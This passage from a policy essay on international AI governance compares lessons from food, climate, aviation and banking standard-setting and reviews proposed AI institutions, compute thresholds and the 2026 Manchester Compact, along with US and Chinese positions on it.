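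But a central body is slow to create, gives lobbyists a single target and may be hard to reform. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and his co-authors add that negotiations on new technologies are harder when a few states have much more at stake than others, or when companies know much more than governments. Both are true of AI. The co-authors also describe a trade-off between wide participation and strict commitments. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without Senate approval, but the country later withdrew.

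On this evidence, naming a body in a treaty gives its standards more legal weight but does not make them stricter. Governments would do better to check that a body can write strict standards before promising to use whatever it produces.

### Separate assessment and fixed review dates

Codex's history most clearly supports a rule that experts assess risks separately from the negotiations over a standard. Codex adopted the residue limits for ractopamine and zilpaterol recommended by JECFA, its expert committee on food additives and veterinary drugs, without weakening them, despite years of argument. But under this rule a standard is only as strict as the experts' methods, and those of JMPR, the equivalent expert body for pesticides, were often less cautious than those of American regulators.

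A review date does little unless somebody has to act on it. The Montreal Protocol requires parties to assess their controls at least every four years, and to convene expert panels at least a year beforehand. Codex's periodic pesticide reviews are not comparably binding, and they are far behind schedule.

If the review fails and the old threshold stays in force, anyone who prefers that threshold can get their way by delaying. They gain even more if it expires and nothing replaces it. A better rule would replace the expired threshold with a stricter default. The European Union's very low default limit for pesticide residues similarly gives companies that want a higher limit a reason to submit data. For AI, the default might bar developers from releasing models above a certain capability until the review is complete. Governments would be reluctant to agree, because a slow committee could then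 keep useful products off the market.

### Recognising another country's controls

Equivalence lets two countries keep different rules if they achieve the same level of protection. Codex adopted guidelines on equivalence for inspection and certification systems in 1999, for food safety measures generally in 2003, and for a country's whole food control system in November 2023. The exporting country must show that its controls achieve the importing country's level of protection. The two countries can limit an agreement to a single category, such as canned seafood, or extend it to all categories.

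Wearne and colleagues consider the guidelines useful but underused. They cite studies that found specific commitments on equivalence in only about 20% of preferential trade agreements. They blame the underuse on a lack of trust and on governments that look for reasons to refuse rather than ways to agree. They acknowledge how little governments have used the guidelines even though, as Codex officials, they can be expected to think well of Codex texts.

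Equivalence would make strict rules easier for developers to comply with, though it would not directly raise the level of an AI standard. If Britain required an outside evaluator to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and Japan achieved the same protection with government testers, Britain could accept Japan's result. A developer would then need only one round of tests and would have less reason to lobby against the British rule.

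The 737 MAX shows the danger of accepting another country's judgement without checking it. Food inspectors can at least test a shipment after accepting the exporter's system. An AI agreement would need to include a similar right to repeat some of the tests, and a duty to report changes to a model or its safeguards.

### How far behind would a standard be?

JECFA set an acceptable daily intake and recommended residue limits for ractopamine in 2004, and Codex adopted the limits in 2012. For zilpaterol, JECFA set an acceptable daily intake in 2013 and recommended residue limits in 2015, which Codex adopted in 2023. In both cases, the limits were adopted eight years after JECFA recommended them. If an AI standard took eight years from assessment to adoption and appeared in 2026, it would rest on evidence from 2018, before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

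These are unusually slow cases, and politics caused most of the delay. Pesticide limits can reach the Codex committee about a year after JMPR's assessment. But even a year is a long time in AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost 1,000 dollars in computing would cost 77 dollars after a year and 6 dollars after two, so an individual could soon afford an ability that once only a well-funded group could.

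The best models are improving quickly too. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and in September 2026 the group reported that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. If a threshold took a year to adopt, the top score would typically rise by almost three times that five-point gap in the meantime. The index does not measure danger, but it gives an idea of how quickly a test could become too easy.

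### A stable standard that points to thresholds kept elsewhere

One option is a standard that rarely changes but refers to thresholds that another body can update quickly. The standard might require every developer to run the current tests and apply stronger safeguards above the current threshold, while a technical committee could maintain the tests and thresholds.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, propose a related division of work in which laws would set what is acceptable and numbered versions of technical standards would specify how a company demonstrates compliance. Their examples concern bias, energy use and the origin of training data, rather than catastrophic misuse. They also acknowledge that an AI model can behave differently in situations that nobody tested before certification.

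Aviation already uses this method for dangerous cargo. An annex to the Chicago Convention contains the general rules and requires governments to make airlines follow a separate set of Technical Instructions. ICAO revises the instructions every two years and can amend them sooner. On 22 February 2016, after tests had shown that fires in lithium-ion batteries could overwhelm an aircraft's fire protection, ICAO's council banned the batteries as cargo on passenger flights. The ban took effect on 1 April and did not require a change to the annex.

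Banking shows how the same method can fail. From 2004, one version of the Basel rules tied the capital a bank needed to ratings from private credit agencies. The rule stayed current because the agencies could update their ratings at any time, but it also let them decide its substance. Companies selling securities paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. Many mortgage securities with top ratings turned out to be very risky in the crisis of 2007–08.

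National law can also prevent updates to a standard from taking effect automatically. American federal agencies, for example, can incorporate only a specific edition of an outside standard into a regulation, so a later update does not apply under that regulation until the agency acts again. A body that can tighten a threshold in six weeks can also loosen it that quickly, unless its rules make loosening harder.

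The approach therefore seems workable only if the standard makes the current thresholds compulsory, and if the body that updates them doesn't depend on developers for money and can act without every member's consent. Otherwise, the weakness would remain, but in a document that fewer people read.

### Proposals for AI institutions

Trager, Harack and colleagues apply the aviation model to AI in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models, for meeting international oversight standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. The organisation could make both policies a condition of certification.

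The import rule would extend further than ordinary product rules. If a carmaker designed a car with a model from an uncertified country, the ban could cover the car even if nobody had sold the model abroad. This would be hard to enforce because such a car looks like any other, so an inspector would have to rely on company records or an audit of the exporting country. The plan also leaves out military AI.

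*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting by governments to inspections of large data centres. A separate Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, keeping assessment apart from rule-making. The paper suggests incentives to join, including access to AI technology or computing resources, and import restrictions like those in aviation.

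Ho and colleagues acknowledge that international standard-setting is slow, so they suggest that the organisation work with faster expert bodies, and that small groups of leading AI countries deal with urgent risks first. These groups can reach decisions more easily but may find it harder to bring in other countries later. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to say which systems the organisation should cover, because a model at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available.

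Government safety institutes could write the standards. Kristina Fort argues for this in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) because the institutes combine technical staff with a government mandate. She considers three groupings: countries that signed the 2024 Seoul declaration on AI safety, a track that includes China, and a process open to all countries. The institutes have less commercial interest in a weak standard than company experts do, but they answer to their governments and have so far worked together only on testing methods.

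*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give safety institutes much more power. If training a model took more computing power than a set threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of these institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. These rules would apply before release, so they would cover models that a company uses only internally.

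Computing power is easier to monitor than danger, because training needs large numbers of chips from a concentrated supply chain. But proposals for international agreements set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Any threshold would also need frequent revision, and some researchers want revisions every couple of months. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 10²⁴ after two to catch equally capable models.

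The power to pause raises a harder problem because evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, which Scholefield and colleagues quote. If the institutes had to prove danger before ordering a pause, they might act too late. If developers had to prove safety, very few models above the threshold might pass. The treaty would also need inspections that states could not easily evade. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a plan for verifying compliance with the convention, partly to protect companies' confidential information, and AI developers could raise the same objection.

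### The Manchester Compact, Washington and Beijing

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
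2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and kept from bad actors.

Reporting and outside checks could become real requirements if the text set deadlines and gave evaluators a right of access. The guardrail on control is still only an aim. The AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

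Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). With aviation audits and bank capital rules, large markets set conditions first and international bodies followed. Britain's market is smaller than America's, but a domestic rule would still give other governments something specific to match or recognise as equivalent.

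Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. The American government has opposed it in advance. In June a State Department official rejected a global framework for governing AI and called for partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

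The US administration does not oppose every standard. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July it was negotiating with American companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. An agreement on test methods that created no new institution and set no common pass mark would conflict least with the American position.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control at the Shenzhen talks, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and it has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*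 (2025) also recommends a system centred on the UN. Researchers based mainly in Beijing drafted it, but it is not an official Chinese position. China has yet to show that it would accept foreign inspectors in a data centre, which is harder to agree to than a UN body.

The G20 works by consensus and cannot compel its members, so the United States could block or weaken the compact. Britain could instead open a stricter text to any government willing to sign. Without the United States, the signatories could not inspect most of the leading developers where they are based, but they could require outside tests before those developers sold to hospitals, banks and government departments in signatory countries. A few small markets could not do this effectively because a developer might stop serving them, but it would be much harder for a developer to give up the European Union, Japan, Canada and Britain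 together.
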